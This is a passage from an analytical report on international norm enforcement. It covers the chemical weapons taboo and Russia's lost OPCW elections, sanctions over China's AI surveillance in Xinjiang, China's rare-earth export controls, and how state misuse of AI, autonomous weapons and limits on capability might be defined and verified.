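The Second World War is the hardest case to explain, because Britain, Germany and the United States had large stocks of gas and didn't use them in battle. Price objects to the obvious explanation, fear of retaliation, because the same fear didn't stop these governments from bombing each other's cities. The United States also didn't use gas in the island battles of 1945, when Japan could hardly have gassed American cities in return.

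The wider record fits deterrence rather well, though. Italy gassed Ethiopians, Japan gassed Chinese troops, and Iraq gassed Iranians and Kurds, none of whom could respond on a similar scale. Germany withheld its nerve agents from the battlefield while murdering people with gas in extermination camps, so moral revulsion can't explain its restraint.

Jeffrey Legro offered a third explanation in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995). He compared the limit on gas with two others that states had tried to set before the war, on submarine attacks against merchant ships and on bombing civilians. Both of the others collapsed. Legro thinks the main difference was how each military already wanted to fight. The German army, for example, had trained for fast attacks, and gas slows an attacker down.

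If Legro is right, the taboo on chemical weapons has seldom been tested, because it mostly forbade something that generals didn't want. Commanders in Ukraine have more reason to want gas, because it can force soldiers out of the trenches and dugouts where both sides spend months.

### What denial shows

The simplest measure of a norm's strength is how often states break it, but that count has to be compared with how many chances they had. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project, recorded 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024. The United States has formally accused two governments, Russia and Sudan, of using chemical weapons that year. That is a low number for 61 conflicts, but the norm can't be credited with all of the restraint, because gas would have been little help in many of those wars and nobody would have wanted to use it.

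Violators' statements are a second measure of a norm's strength. In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that disputes over whether a rule is right damage it more than disputes over whether it applies to a particular case. Similarly, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception to that rule.

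By this measure the norm against tear gas in war has become stronger since the 1960s. American forces used thousands of tonnes of CS tear gas in Vietnam, often to drive enemy soldiers out of bunkers and tunnels. The US government openly defended the practice, arguing that the Geneva Protocol didn't cover tear gas. The UN General Assembly disagreed in 1969 by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions. Ukraine now accuses Russia of similar tactics, but Russia doesn't claim that they are legal.

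In 1975 President Gerald Ford renounced the first use of CS, a tear gas, in war, except for defensive purposes such as rescuing downed aircrew. American troops had left Vietnam two years earlier, so the value of CS to the United States (V) had already fallen a great deal. Nobody had sanctioned the United States over CS, so this looks like a norm restraining the world's largest economy without sanctions, but the fall in V made CS easier to give up.

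Russia has continued to deny that its forces used riot control agents in Ukraine. In October 2023, seven governments used a procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention to ask Russia whether they had, and how it explained a report on the subject by its own First Channel television, according to Germany (2023). In November 2024, Russia told the OPCW that its investigation confirmed only that Ukraine had used such agents against Russians, according to FDD (2024), an American think tank. Two years later, Russia's envoy claimed that Ukraine's 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026).

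One can read these denials as respect for the norm. A government that denies using gas concedes that using it would be wrong, and it can't easily ask other states to accept the practice. Russia also accuses Ukraine of using gas, which would be pointless if Russia thought nobody objected to its use.

But a guilty government has at least as much reason to deny as an innocent one, so its denial is very weak evidence of what its army will do next. Russia's denials are better evidence that its diplomats expect other governments to disapprove of gas. A denial would mean more if Russia also accepted some risk or loss, for example by letting inspectors question the accused units or by punishing soldiers who dropped the grenades. The television report and the video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel suggest that some Russians saw little to be ashamed of, so the stigma may be weaker among soldiers at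 the front than among diplomats in The Hague.

Russia also attacks the investigators' credibility. In October 2026, Russia and 17 other states asked the UN Secretary-General to review the UN's mechanism for investigating chemical and biological attacks, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). A violator that can discredit every finding gets much of the benefit of abolishing the rule without having to argue against it.

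### Four lost elections

Until 2023, Russia had sat on the OPCW's Executive Council for the organisation's entire history. It has now lost four elections in a row for Eastern Europe's seats. The table combines figures from Online.UA's *Russia was not re-elected to the OPCW Executive Council*, Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia excluded from key Chemical Weapons Council for second year in row* (2024), Krychkovska's *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025), and TASS. The last column is calculated from the vote totals.

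| Year | Seats | Votes for Russia | Votes for the winners | States that left Russia out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 65 | Ukraine 126, Poland 123, Lithuania 76 | 50% |
| 2024 | 2 | 56 | Czechia 128, North Macedonia 86 | About 59% |
| 2025 | 3 | 51 | Slovenia 122, Slovakia 107, Ukraine 99 | About 60% |
| 2026 | 2 | 46 | Poland 117, Estonia 111 | About 66% |

The calculation assumes that each state votes for as many candidates as there are seats. The assumption fits the 2023 votes, which add up to 390, exactly three for each of 130 states. It also fits a complaint by Russia's envoy, reported by TASS in 2026, that the voting formula had forced Russia and its supporters to vote for its rivals. There was always one more candidate than seats, so each state in effect chose one to leave out. In 2023, 65 states left out Russia and 54 left out Lithuania, so a few governments could have reversed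 the result by voting differently. The gap was much wider in 2026, when 91 states left out Russia and 26 left out Estonia.

A Council seat gives a state one of 41 votes on compliance, a share in supervising the OPCW's staff, and a part in the negotiations before a decision. A single vote can matter, since the Council's 2020 decision setting a deadline for Syria passed with only one vote more than it needed. Electing Poland to a seat instead of Russia may replace a vote against such a decision with a vote for it.

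Otherwise Russia has lost little. It remains a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention and a member of the OPCW, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*, and it still votes in the Conference, a right that Syria lost. Losing the seat did not visibly change its army's conduct either. Ukraine recorded more gas attacks in 2025, after Russia had lost two elections, than in the war's first three years combined.

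Russia seems to want its seat on the OPCW Executive Council back. Before the 2024 vote, its envoy argued that Russia had almost 37% of the declared sites in Eastern Europe that are subject to OPCW inspection, and that it had destroyed the world's largest chemical arsenal, according to TASS's *Russia fails to get seat at OPCW Executive Council*. The first argument appeals to Russia's industrial importance, and it didn't persuade enough members.

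### The war or the gas?

The votes may be a penalty for invading Ukraine more than for using gas there. Russia kept its seat on the Council after the poisonings of Skripal in 2018 and Navalny in 2020, although other members may have had no real chance to vote it off, because regional groups often agree on their candidates in advance. It lost the seat in November 2023, before the OPCW had confirmed any use of riot control agents in Ukraine. That month it also lost two elections unrelated to chemical weapons, one to keep a judge on the International Court of Justice and one for the board of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency.

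Some governments say the gas mattered too. In *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected*, Lithuania's foreign ministry attributed the 2023 result to both Russia's aggression against Ukraine and its violations of the convention. Ukraine's foreign ministry claimed in 2024 that a grenade and soil samples it had recently submitted were a "crucial argument" for keeping Russia out. Both governments had campaigned against Russia.

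Russia's support kept falling as the OPCW confirmed more samples, but the war continued too, and the ballots are secret, so nobody can ask individual governments to explain a change. If Russia won back seats elsewhere after a peace deal and still lost at the OPCW, the gas would be the better explanation. For now, the war probably explains most of the result. A government considering using gas without invading anybody could therefore conclude from Russia's record that it would keep its seat.

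### Who signed in November 2026

On 25 November 2026, the day after the latest election, officials from 34 states and the EU called on Russia to stop using toxic chemicals and riot control agents on the battlefield. Nasz Dziennik's *Ponad 30 państw potępiło Rosję za stosowanie zakazanych środków chemicznych* (2026) lists the signatories as the non-proliferation directors of all 27 EU members and of Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Britain and Ukraine. That makes 35 states, so the count of 34 may leave out Ukraine. Directors are civil servants several ranks below a minister, so this is a mild form of condemnation.

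If trade also limits condemnation, Russia's biggest customers should be missing from the list. The table shows the five largest buyers of Russian fossil fuels in October 2026, with data from Wickenden (2026), *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *India Becomes Second-Largest Buyer Of Russian Fossil Fuels In October*.

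| Buyer | Purchases in October 2026 | Signed the statement |
|---|---|---|
| China | €10.7 billion | No |
| India | €6.4 billion | No |
| European Union | €2.2 billion | Yes, with all its members |
| Turkey | €1.1 billion | No |
| South Korea | €488 million | No |

Four of the five didn't sign, which fits the idea, but relations with Russia and with the West seem to explain states' choices better than fuel purchases do. China also voted against suspending Syria's rights in 2021, though Syria sold it next to nothing. Turkey was already a large customer in 2025, when it joined an earlier UN statement in which Lithuania expressed concern about Russia's use of the same agents. The United States joined in 2025 but not in 2026, although it has banned Russian oil since 2022.

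Dependence on Russian fuel should also be measured against the size of the buyer's economy. In September 2026, Hungary bought €475 million of it and Slovakia €390 million, according to Sputnik's *能源与清洁空气研究中心：欧盟9月跻身俄能源三大进口方之列* (2026). Those purchases equal roughly 2.5% of Hungary's monthly output and more than 3% of Slovakia's, compared with under 1.5% for India and under 1% for China. Hungary and Slovakia, which relied on Russia most for their size, therefore signed, while India and China, which bought the most in total, did not.

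EU membership complicates this, because Hungary and Slovakia would have stood out by refusing to sign something that the other 25 members supported. Still, their signatures show that a government can condemn a supplier and keep buying from it. Russia kept selling to both countries after earlier condemnations, so they had little reason to expect retaliation. Trade may limit condemnation more when the violator retaliates against states that criticize it.

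The number of signatures also does not establish a falling trend. In November 2024, Ukraine joined a statement on behalf of 59 states, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine joins statement in support of implementation of Chemical Weapons Convention*. But that statement supported the convention in general, including its rule on riot control agents, which governments can agree to more easily than to an accusation against Russia.

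### Is the taboo eroding?

Britain told the OPCW's members in November 2026 that the norm against chemical weapons was under more pressure than at any time since states signed the convention banning them (the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero published the speech). It cited Russia first and then Sudan, where it said reports suggested "more systematic use". The United States determined in 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, but it published no evidence, and Sudan denied the charge. Britain treats the matter as unproven and wants Sudan to investigate and share its findings with the OPCW, though a government's investigation of its own army is unlikely to settle the question.

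The norm against chemical weapons may be eroding. Syria, Russia and perhaps Sudan have used gas within little more than a decade, and Syria and Russia did so for years without a penalty that stopped them. In March 2026, Germany's representative argued that members who want to uphold the convention have to keep calling out each breach, as in Syria earlier and Ukraine now (Korczynski (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*). Tear gas rarely kills, but its use in war should be called out too, because a soldier who smells something strange in a trench can't tell whether it is CS, a tear gas, or something worse, and his commanders may respond as if it were worse. Crowley, Dando and Jordt (2024), in *Development and use of riot control agents in armed conflict*, therefore urged states to reaffirm the ban on using it in war.

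Other evidence suggests that governments still believe in the ban on chemical weapons. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, and no member has ever left. By contrast, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all announced in 2025 that they would withdraw from the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and argued openly that they might need mines against Russia. None of the five has asked for chemical weapons. Violators have also become less willing to admit using them. In July 1988 Iraq's foreign minister admitted that his country had used chemical weapons and said that Iran had done it first, whereas Syria and Russia have not admitted any use.

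Both sides can accept all these facts, because they disagree about whether one violation weakens the pressure against the next. Suppose ten governments would gain 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 from using gas, and norm pressure imposes a penalty of 8.5 on a violator while nobody else is violating. The two with the most to gain use it. If each violator reduces the penalty by 0.5, it falls to 7.5 and a third government joins in. The penalty is then 7, which is enough to hold back the other seven. But if each violator reduces the penalty by 1, it falls to 6.5 after the first two, and two more join. It then falls to 4.5, two more follow, and eventually all ten use gas. Both cases begin with the same two violators, so an early count of violations can't distinguish them.

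The governments to watch are therefore those that could use gas and would gain from it, but so far haven't used it. Ukraine is the clearest example. Its soldiers face Russians in similar trenches, and it could drop the same kind of grenade from its own drones. Russia says Ukraine already does, but the OPCW has announced no such finding. Many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind when they ratified the Geneva Protocol, but Ukraine claims no such right. The norm is eroding if armies that have watched this war begin to order gas grenades for their drones, or if a government publicly defends using them. If only the same few governments use gas over the next several wars, and they all still deny it, the norm is holding. A rise in reported attacks would not be enough to tell which is happening, because drones now film much of the front and the rise could simply reflect better detection.

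## Retaliation: China, surveillance technology and rare earths

China's economy is much larger than Russia's, and China refines nearly all of the world's supply of certain metals that foreign factories can't do without. It has also used AI to surveil the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who make up about 45% of Xinjiang's 26 million residents. This surveillance is the closest precedent for AI misuse by an economically important state.

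No treaty specifically bans this kind of surveillance, so the UN's human rights office, OHCHR (2022), judged it by general human rights law. China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty that protects privacy, so its only obligation under the covenant is to avoid defeating the covenant's purpose. The foreign response to Xinjiang therefore shows how willing governments were to punish China, but not how they would have enforced a ban that China had accepted.

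### What investigators found in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang feed information about residents into a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flags people for investigation. In 2018 the campaign group Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officers use to communicate with the platform, and hired a German security company to reverse-engineer it.

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes a police platform that tracked phones, identity cards and vehicles. Police recorded details as small as the colour of a person's car. The platform could prompt officers to investigate someone who used more electricity than normal or left their registered area without permission, and it treated 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. Officers detained some of the people it flagged and sent them to political education camps, which by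 credible estimates held up to a million people.

Not all of this requires AI. A simple rule can flag somebody who uses a phone registered to another person. Human Rights Watch couldn't show how the system reached its decisions because it never connected to the platform's servers. But the platform also used facial recognition cameras, according to the South China Morning Post's *China using big data as repression tool in restive Xinjiang region*, which cites procurement notices.

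OHCHR interviewed 40 people, including 26 who had been detained or had worked in detention facilities, and compared their accounts with official data, satellite images and leaked documents. It concluded that the surveillance could automatically flag behaviour such as downloading religious material, and that being flagged could lead to detention. It also concluded that the arbitrary detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims may amount to crimes against humanity, although it couldn't establish the exact extent of the abuses in the camps.

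The Chinese government says it was fighting terrorism and separatism, and that Xinjiang has had no terrorist incidents since 2016. A regional spokesman dismissed the UN assessment as based on "false information and rumors" (China Daily's *Xinjiang hits back over UN assessment*). China also says its surveillance cameras follow international practice and don't target any ethnic group (Al Jazeera's *UN, China present opposed reports on Uighurs in Xinjiang*).

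Human Rights Watch's evidence partly supports that last claim. Most of the app's criteria don't mention ethnicity or religion, and the platform seems to collect data on everyone in the region. But neutral criteria can affect one group much more than others. The app directed officers to investigate people whose relatives had foreign links, which probably affected Uyghurs and Kazakhs with family abroad more than most Han Chinese. OHCHR also cites reports that police systematically stopped members of ethnic minorities at checkpoints while others passed through "green channels".

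### Export controls on surveillance companies

In October 2019 the United States added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List of foreign buyers. Suppliers need an American licence to sell to anyone on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) names 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies. The companies include Hikvision and Dahua, which are among the world's largest makers of security cameras, and the AI developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. Officials would normally refuse a licence, but would consider applications case by case for some protective goods, such as equipment against chemical or biological agents.

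Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to ensure that American technology wasn't used for repression, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*. That is more modest than ending the surveillance, and the US government was slow to pursue even that. Human Rights Watch named the platform's supplier, a subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor, in May 2019, but the United States didn't add it to the list until July 2021.

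The restrictions hurt some of the companies without ruining them. Hikvision sells mostly within China, and its revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to 92 billion in 2024, although its profit fell slightly. SenseTime postponed its stock market listing in December 2021, after the United States barred Americans from investing in it, but raised about $740 million in Hong Kong later that month.

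After the United States added five of Hikvision's Xinjiang subsidiaries to the list in March 2023, the company reportedly ended their contracts in the region. This is the one sign of an effect in Xinjiang itself, and another Chinese supplier could presumably take over the work.

### Four officials and a stalled investment treaty

On 22 March 2021, the EU, Britain and Canada imposed asset freezes and travel bans on four officials in Xinjiang and sanctioned a police body there. The United States had already sanctioned two of the four and now added the other two. Its allies did not sanction Chen Quanguo, the Communist Party secretary who ran the region, although the United States had done so in 2020 and Human Rights Watch had called for sanctions on him by name.

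China retaliated the same day against ten Europeans, including five members of the European Parliament, and four organisations. It barred the individuals from the country and restricted business with it. Within a week, China took similar measures against Britons, Americans and Canadians. Chinese consumers also boycotted H&M, a Swedish clothing company that had expressed concern about forced labour, and its sales in China fell by roughly a quarter in the following months.

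China's sanctions on Europeans backfired. In December 2020 the EU and China had agreed in principle on an investment treaty. Journalists had published the operating manual for the Xinjiang camps more than a year earlier, according to ICIJ's *UN reports China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang camps*. Like Germany with Nord Stream 2, the EU had kept negotiating despite the abuses. But the treaty needed the European Parliament's approval, and in May 2021 members voted 599 to 30 to stop considering it while China's sanctions remained. When China lifted its sanctions on serving members in April 2025, the Parliament still hadn't approved the treaty.

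China had penalised people whose votes it needed and who lost little by defying it. European companies that wanted better access to the Chinese market had more to lose, but they couldn't vote on the treaty.

### The UN vote on a debate

China was more successful at the UN. Its foreign ministry claimed that more than 60 countries had signed a letter opposing the release of OHCHR's assessment, according to the Daily Times. On 6 October 2022, Western governments asked the UN Human Rights Council only to debate Xinjiang, and lost by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions, after Chinese lobbying (DW's *UN Human Rights Council against opening debate on Xinjiang* (2022)). Indonesia, Pakistan, Qatar and Senegal, all Muslim-majority countries, voted against the debate, while India, Brazil and Ukraine abstained, according to GMA Network's *UN Human Rights Council rejects holding Xinjiang debate* (2022).

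RFE/RL's *West Rebuked In UN Rights Council Vote To Debate China's Treatment* (2022) suggests that many developing countries were afraid of losing Chinese investment. If so, China's economic importance protected it even from discussion. However, Germany, Japan and South Korea voted for the debate although China was the largest trading partner of each. A government that depends on Chinese loans may be easier to intimidate than one whose machinery China needs. Some governments may also have voted no because they didn't want the Council to debate their own human rights records next.

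### The import ban and the trade figures

The strongest economic measure is an American law that took effect in June 2022. It presumes that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involves forced labour and blocks those goods unless the importer shows otherwise by "clear and convincing evidence". The law is only indirectly connected to surveillance. OHCHR found indications of coercion in the region's employment schemes, including those linked to the camps.

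By mid-2025, American customs officers had stopped goods worth about $3.7 billion under this law, equal to about 0.3% of US imports from China over the same three years, though they later released some of the goods. The true effect is larger, because importers also stopped ordering goods they expected to lose. But Xinjiang's exports to the United States reached a two-year high soon after the law took effect, according to a headline in the South China Morning Post article *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*.

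Companies can also face conflicting demands from the two governments. In February 2025, China blacklisted PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, after investigating whether it had boycotted Xinjiang cotton.

Overall trade with China grew after the first penalties, as the table shows.

| Goods imported from China | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $451 billion | $435 billion | $536 billion | $439 billion |
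| European Union | About €360 billion | About €385 billion | More than €600 billion | About €520 billion |

In 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs in a trade dispute, American imports from China fell by about $130 billion, to roughly $310 billion. That drop is many times the value of the goods stopped over Xinjiang, which suggests that fear of losing Chinese goods can't fully explain the weak penalties. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Trump considered lower imports from China a benefit.

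There is little evidence that the penalties changed what China did in Xinjiang. In December 2019 officials claimed that everyone in the camps had "graduated". This was two months after the first export restrictions, but also just after the leaks. OHCHR then saw signs of more and longer prison sentences, which suggest the authorities had moved detention into the prison system. In August 2024 OHCHR said many problematic laws and policies remained in place (VOA, 2024). China did ratify two conventions on forced labour in 2022, as the EU had asked during the investment talks, but it could do this without admitting anything.

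### China's control of rare earths

China's response over Xinjiang had been fairly mild, but in a 2025 dispute over tariffs and technology it showed how much more harm it could do.

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in magnets, jet engines and chipmaking equipment. China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024 and refined 91% of them, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Many countries have deposits, but separating the metals is difficult. China itself depends on foreign ore. A mining executive quoted in Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026) estimates that over 90% of the heavier rare earths come from Myanmar.

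On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced new tariffs, China began to require export licences for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, and for some magnets that contain them. An exporter has to tell the Ministry of Commerce who the customer is and what the material is for, and the ministry can take 45 working days to decide.

Australia Group members use the same licensing method to keep chemicals away from suspected weapons programmes. It also works well for coercion, because officials can slow exports without announcing a ban and can approve sales to one country while delaying sales to another. They also learn from licence applications which foreign companies depend on which metal, much as a state that controls a financial hub can learn who is paying whom.

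Factories ran short of rare earth magnets within weeks. China's exports of the magnets in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week that month, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan. By early June, European parts makers reported that China had approved only about a quarter of their applications and that several production lines had stopped.

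### What the United States gave up

In May 2025 the United States cut its new tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%, and China cut its own from 125% to 10%. Rare earths were only one reason for the cuts. Tariffs at the higher rates had nearly stopped trade between the two countries and were hurting American importers.

The June agreement was more clearly about rare earths. The United States had responded to slow deliveries by restricting sales to China of chip design software, jet engine parts and ethane, so each side was withholding goods that the other couldn't quickly replace. Under the agreement, the United States lifted those restrictions in return for more Chinese export licences for rare earths.

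In October China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. But after meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, he halved an existing 20% tariff, and China paused the October controls for a year.

The United States also suspended a new rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company. The rule would have covered subsidiaries of the surveillance companies that the United States had listed over abuses in Xinjiang. China had used its rare earths to weaken an export control that served several purposes, including responding to human rights abuses, even though the two governments weren't arguing about Xinjiang.

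### Where the controls stand in late 2026

In November 2026, China extended its pause on the October controls by two months (Reuters, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). But the pause never covered the April licensing rules (Kern, 2026, *Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen*). China has also suspended some separate restrictions on exports to the United States, which it imposed in December 2024 after the Biden administration tightened controls on chip technology (VOA, 2026, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*).

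| Materials | Chinese control | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yttrium, dysprosium, terbium and four other rare earths | Export licences since April 2025 | In force |
| Five more rare earths and some foreign-made goods | Controls announced in October 2025 | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
| Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | Ban on sales to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, but licensing rules and a ban on military sales remain |
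| Graphite | Stricter review of sales to the United States | On hold until 27 January 2027, but other controls remain |

These short extensions let China renew the threat every few weeks while the two governments negotiate. In November, the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

Japan is in a worse position. It received 4,000 kilograms of yttrium oxide from China in September 2026, down from 51,000 a year earlier, and Investing News Network reports that China has exported no dysprosium or terbium oxide to Japan this year. TechNews' *中國稀土禁令發威！氧化釔驚現 150 倍價差，西方半導體與軍工臨斷鏈危機* (2026) attributes the tighter controls partly to Chinese anger at remarks about Taiwan by Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Japanese officials have asked the United States to help persuade China to ease the curbs, but China has defended them (EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid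 Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026)).

If Takaichi's remarks were the main reason China retaliated, governments can't assume that only sanctions will provoke it. Russia's customers could condemn it without losing their fuel supply, but a government that condemns China could leave its own manufacturers without a material they need.

### Why such a small export is such a strong threat

The retaliation term R in the earlier inequality depends on what other industries make with the material, and those products can be worth far more than the material itself. Suppose a car sells for $30,000 and contains $5 worth of a rare earth. If the price of the metal rises 125-fold, the car costs $620 more to make, a serious expense that the manufacturer might still be able to pay. If it can't get the metal at all, it loses a $30,000 sale.

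This helps explain why yttrium cost about $1.15 million a ton in Europe in November 2026 but $9,144 in China. Companies will pay very high prices for a small amount of material that keeps a factory running. The International Energy Agency estimated that the full October controls could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure counts all production that depends on the materials, so the actual loss would be much smaller. China's exports of rare earths and magnets, however, were worth only around $3.5 billion in 2024. China can therefore credibly threaten great harm, because it would give up only about 0.1% of its exports.

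As with the Congo's cobalt, China's concentrated supply matters more than the size of its economy, and no one outside China can yet replace its yttrium. The harm from restricting that supply also falls on a few carmakers, defence contractors and chip companies with easy access to ministers. Few people would lobby as hard for Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The European parliamentarians whom China sanctioned in 2021 suffered no such losses, so they had no reason to seek a compromise.

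As with financial hubs, each time China uses this power, it gives customers a reason to find alternatives, which may be partly why it paused some controls. But even determined customers need years to find them.

### New suppliers, joint responses and stockpiles

Japan began looking for other suppliers after 2010, when China held back rare earth exports during a dispute over a fishing boat captain. Japan financed Lynas, an Australian mining company, and over the next decade reduced China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. But most of the new supply was lighter rare earths, which is why Japan is still so short of yttrium and dysprosium.

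Lynas started producing small amounts of dysprosium in Malaysia in 2025, but it doesn't expect to produce yttrium there until 2028, according to Kern. USA Rare Earth has so far delivered only samples of yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant.

New producers also need protection from low prices. If China relaxes its controls just as a new plant opens, the plant may not be able to compete. In 2025 the Pentagon therefore guaranteed MP Materials, an American producer, a minimum price for neodymium and praseodymium, two lighter rare earths used in magnets. By the third quarter of 2026, the price outside China had fallen below that minimum. From January 2027 the Pentagon will also stop buying magnets that contain Chinese rare earths. This should create steady demand for other suppliers, but for now American buyers are bidding up the price of dysprosium and terbium to get supplies before the deadline.

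Governments can also respond to coercion together. Since December 2023, the EU has had an anti-coercion instrument that lets it answer pressure on any member with tariffs, limits on investment or exclusion from public contracts. It created the instrument after China blocked Lithuanian exports in a dispute over Taiwan. A qualified majority of governments can decide that coercion has occurred, so a single member can't protect China with a veto, as it could when the EU votes on sanctions against officials.

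This process is slow because the European Commission can take about four months to examine a case, governments then need around two more to decide, and negotiations come before any penalty. The EU never used the instrument in its first two years. The threat of a joint response might still deter China, and the US exchange with China in June 2025 suggests that a counter-threat can restore some supplies. But such a threat only works if the EU is willing to withhold something China can't easily replace, such as advanced chipmaking machines, and is prepared for China to retaliate again.

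Stockpiles are the only defence that works immediately, and they can be cheap if a government buys early. Suppose Japan needs 51 tonnes of yttrium oxide a month, the amount it imported in September 2025. To manage without imports for the 33 months from April 2025 to the start of 2028, it would have needed about 1,700 tonnes. At November 2026 prices, that would cost about $15 million in China and nearly $2 billion in Europe.

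One month's imports may not be typical, and buying so much at once would have raised the price. The calculation also relies on hindsight, since a government has to guess years ahead which of many obscure materials China will restrict. It may not know what its own companies already have in stock. Chi Hin Ling, who tracks metal prices at the research firm Argus, told Bloomberg that nobody has a clear view of how much yttrium is in warehouses.

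## What counts as AI misuse by a state, and how it could be proved

Governments need to agree on what an AI ban covers, and have evidence that a state has broken it, before they can weigh the ban's value against a shortage of yttrium. The ban could cover particular uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, a type of weapon, such as drones that choose their own targets, or any AI system above a certain level of capability. International law already forbids some of these uses and applies general rules to the weapons, but it doesn't limit how capable AI systems can be.

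### Uses of AI

Existing law is clearest on chemical and biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing chemical weapons by any method, so a state that uses AI to design a nerve agent for its army breaks it. The convention also forbids members to help "anyone" develop such weapons, which would cover giving another army an AI model built for designing nerve agents. A government probably doesn't break the convention by letting a company publish a general-purpose model that a stranger later misuses. The Biological Weapons Convention has similar rules for germs and toxins.

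The law on cyberattacks has larger gaps. The UN Charter forbids force, and many governments accept that a cyberattack can count as force if it kills people or destroys equipment. In 2015 UN members also endorsed voluntary norms, including one against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. Governments have always spied on each other and have never agreed that spying, including stealing files, is illegal. Using AI to do it faster doesn't change that. A ban on AI-run espionage would require governments to give up something that most of them do.

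Repression falls under general human rights law, which the UN's human rights office applied to China's surveillance in Xinjiang. In 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature a binding treaty that requires the countries that join to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights. However, they don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, the reason governments usually give for surveillance.

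### Weapons that choose their own targets

After a person activates an autonomous weapon, it uses sensors to select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know what it will hit, when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Some of these weapons don't use AI, and many military drones aren't autonomous, because a person steers them and decides when to fire.

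No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the laws of war apply to them. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions. An army breaks these rules if it releases a drone that can't tell soldiers from farmers in an area where both are present. But the rules mostly govern how an army attacks, so they don't stop it from building and storing autonomous weapons.

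States have discussed a specific ban on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At the treaty's latest review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

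Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so members settled on "develop". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference hadn't agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

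In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. That majority couldn't decide the matter in Geneva, where all 128 parties have to agree. Some observers therefore suggest negotiating elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons without them would leave out some of the countries most able to build such weapons, although it might still stigmatize them.

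A ban would also be hard to enforce because the same drone might fly under human control or choose its own targets, depending on its software. Investigators can find tear gas in the soil of a trench two days after an attack, but they can't tell from a crater whether a person chose the target. They would need the drone's software and records, which the army that launched it has good reason to withhold.

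### Limits on capability

A ban on capability would apply before anyone misused a system. States could agree not to train AI models above a certain size, or not to release a model until it had passed safety tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of testing whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and delaying wide release until the developer has dealt with any unmanageable risk.

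No treaty limits the amount of computing used to train an AI model, but some domestic laws use it as a threshold. The EU, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer of such a model has extra duties but isn't forbidden to train it.

The amount of computing is easier to define than danger, but it is only a rough proxy because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. Baker and colleagues concede that even if inspectors could prove that a model stayed below a limit, someone would still have to show that the limit reduced the risk.

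### How AI differs from chemical weapons

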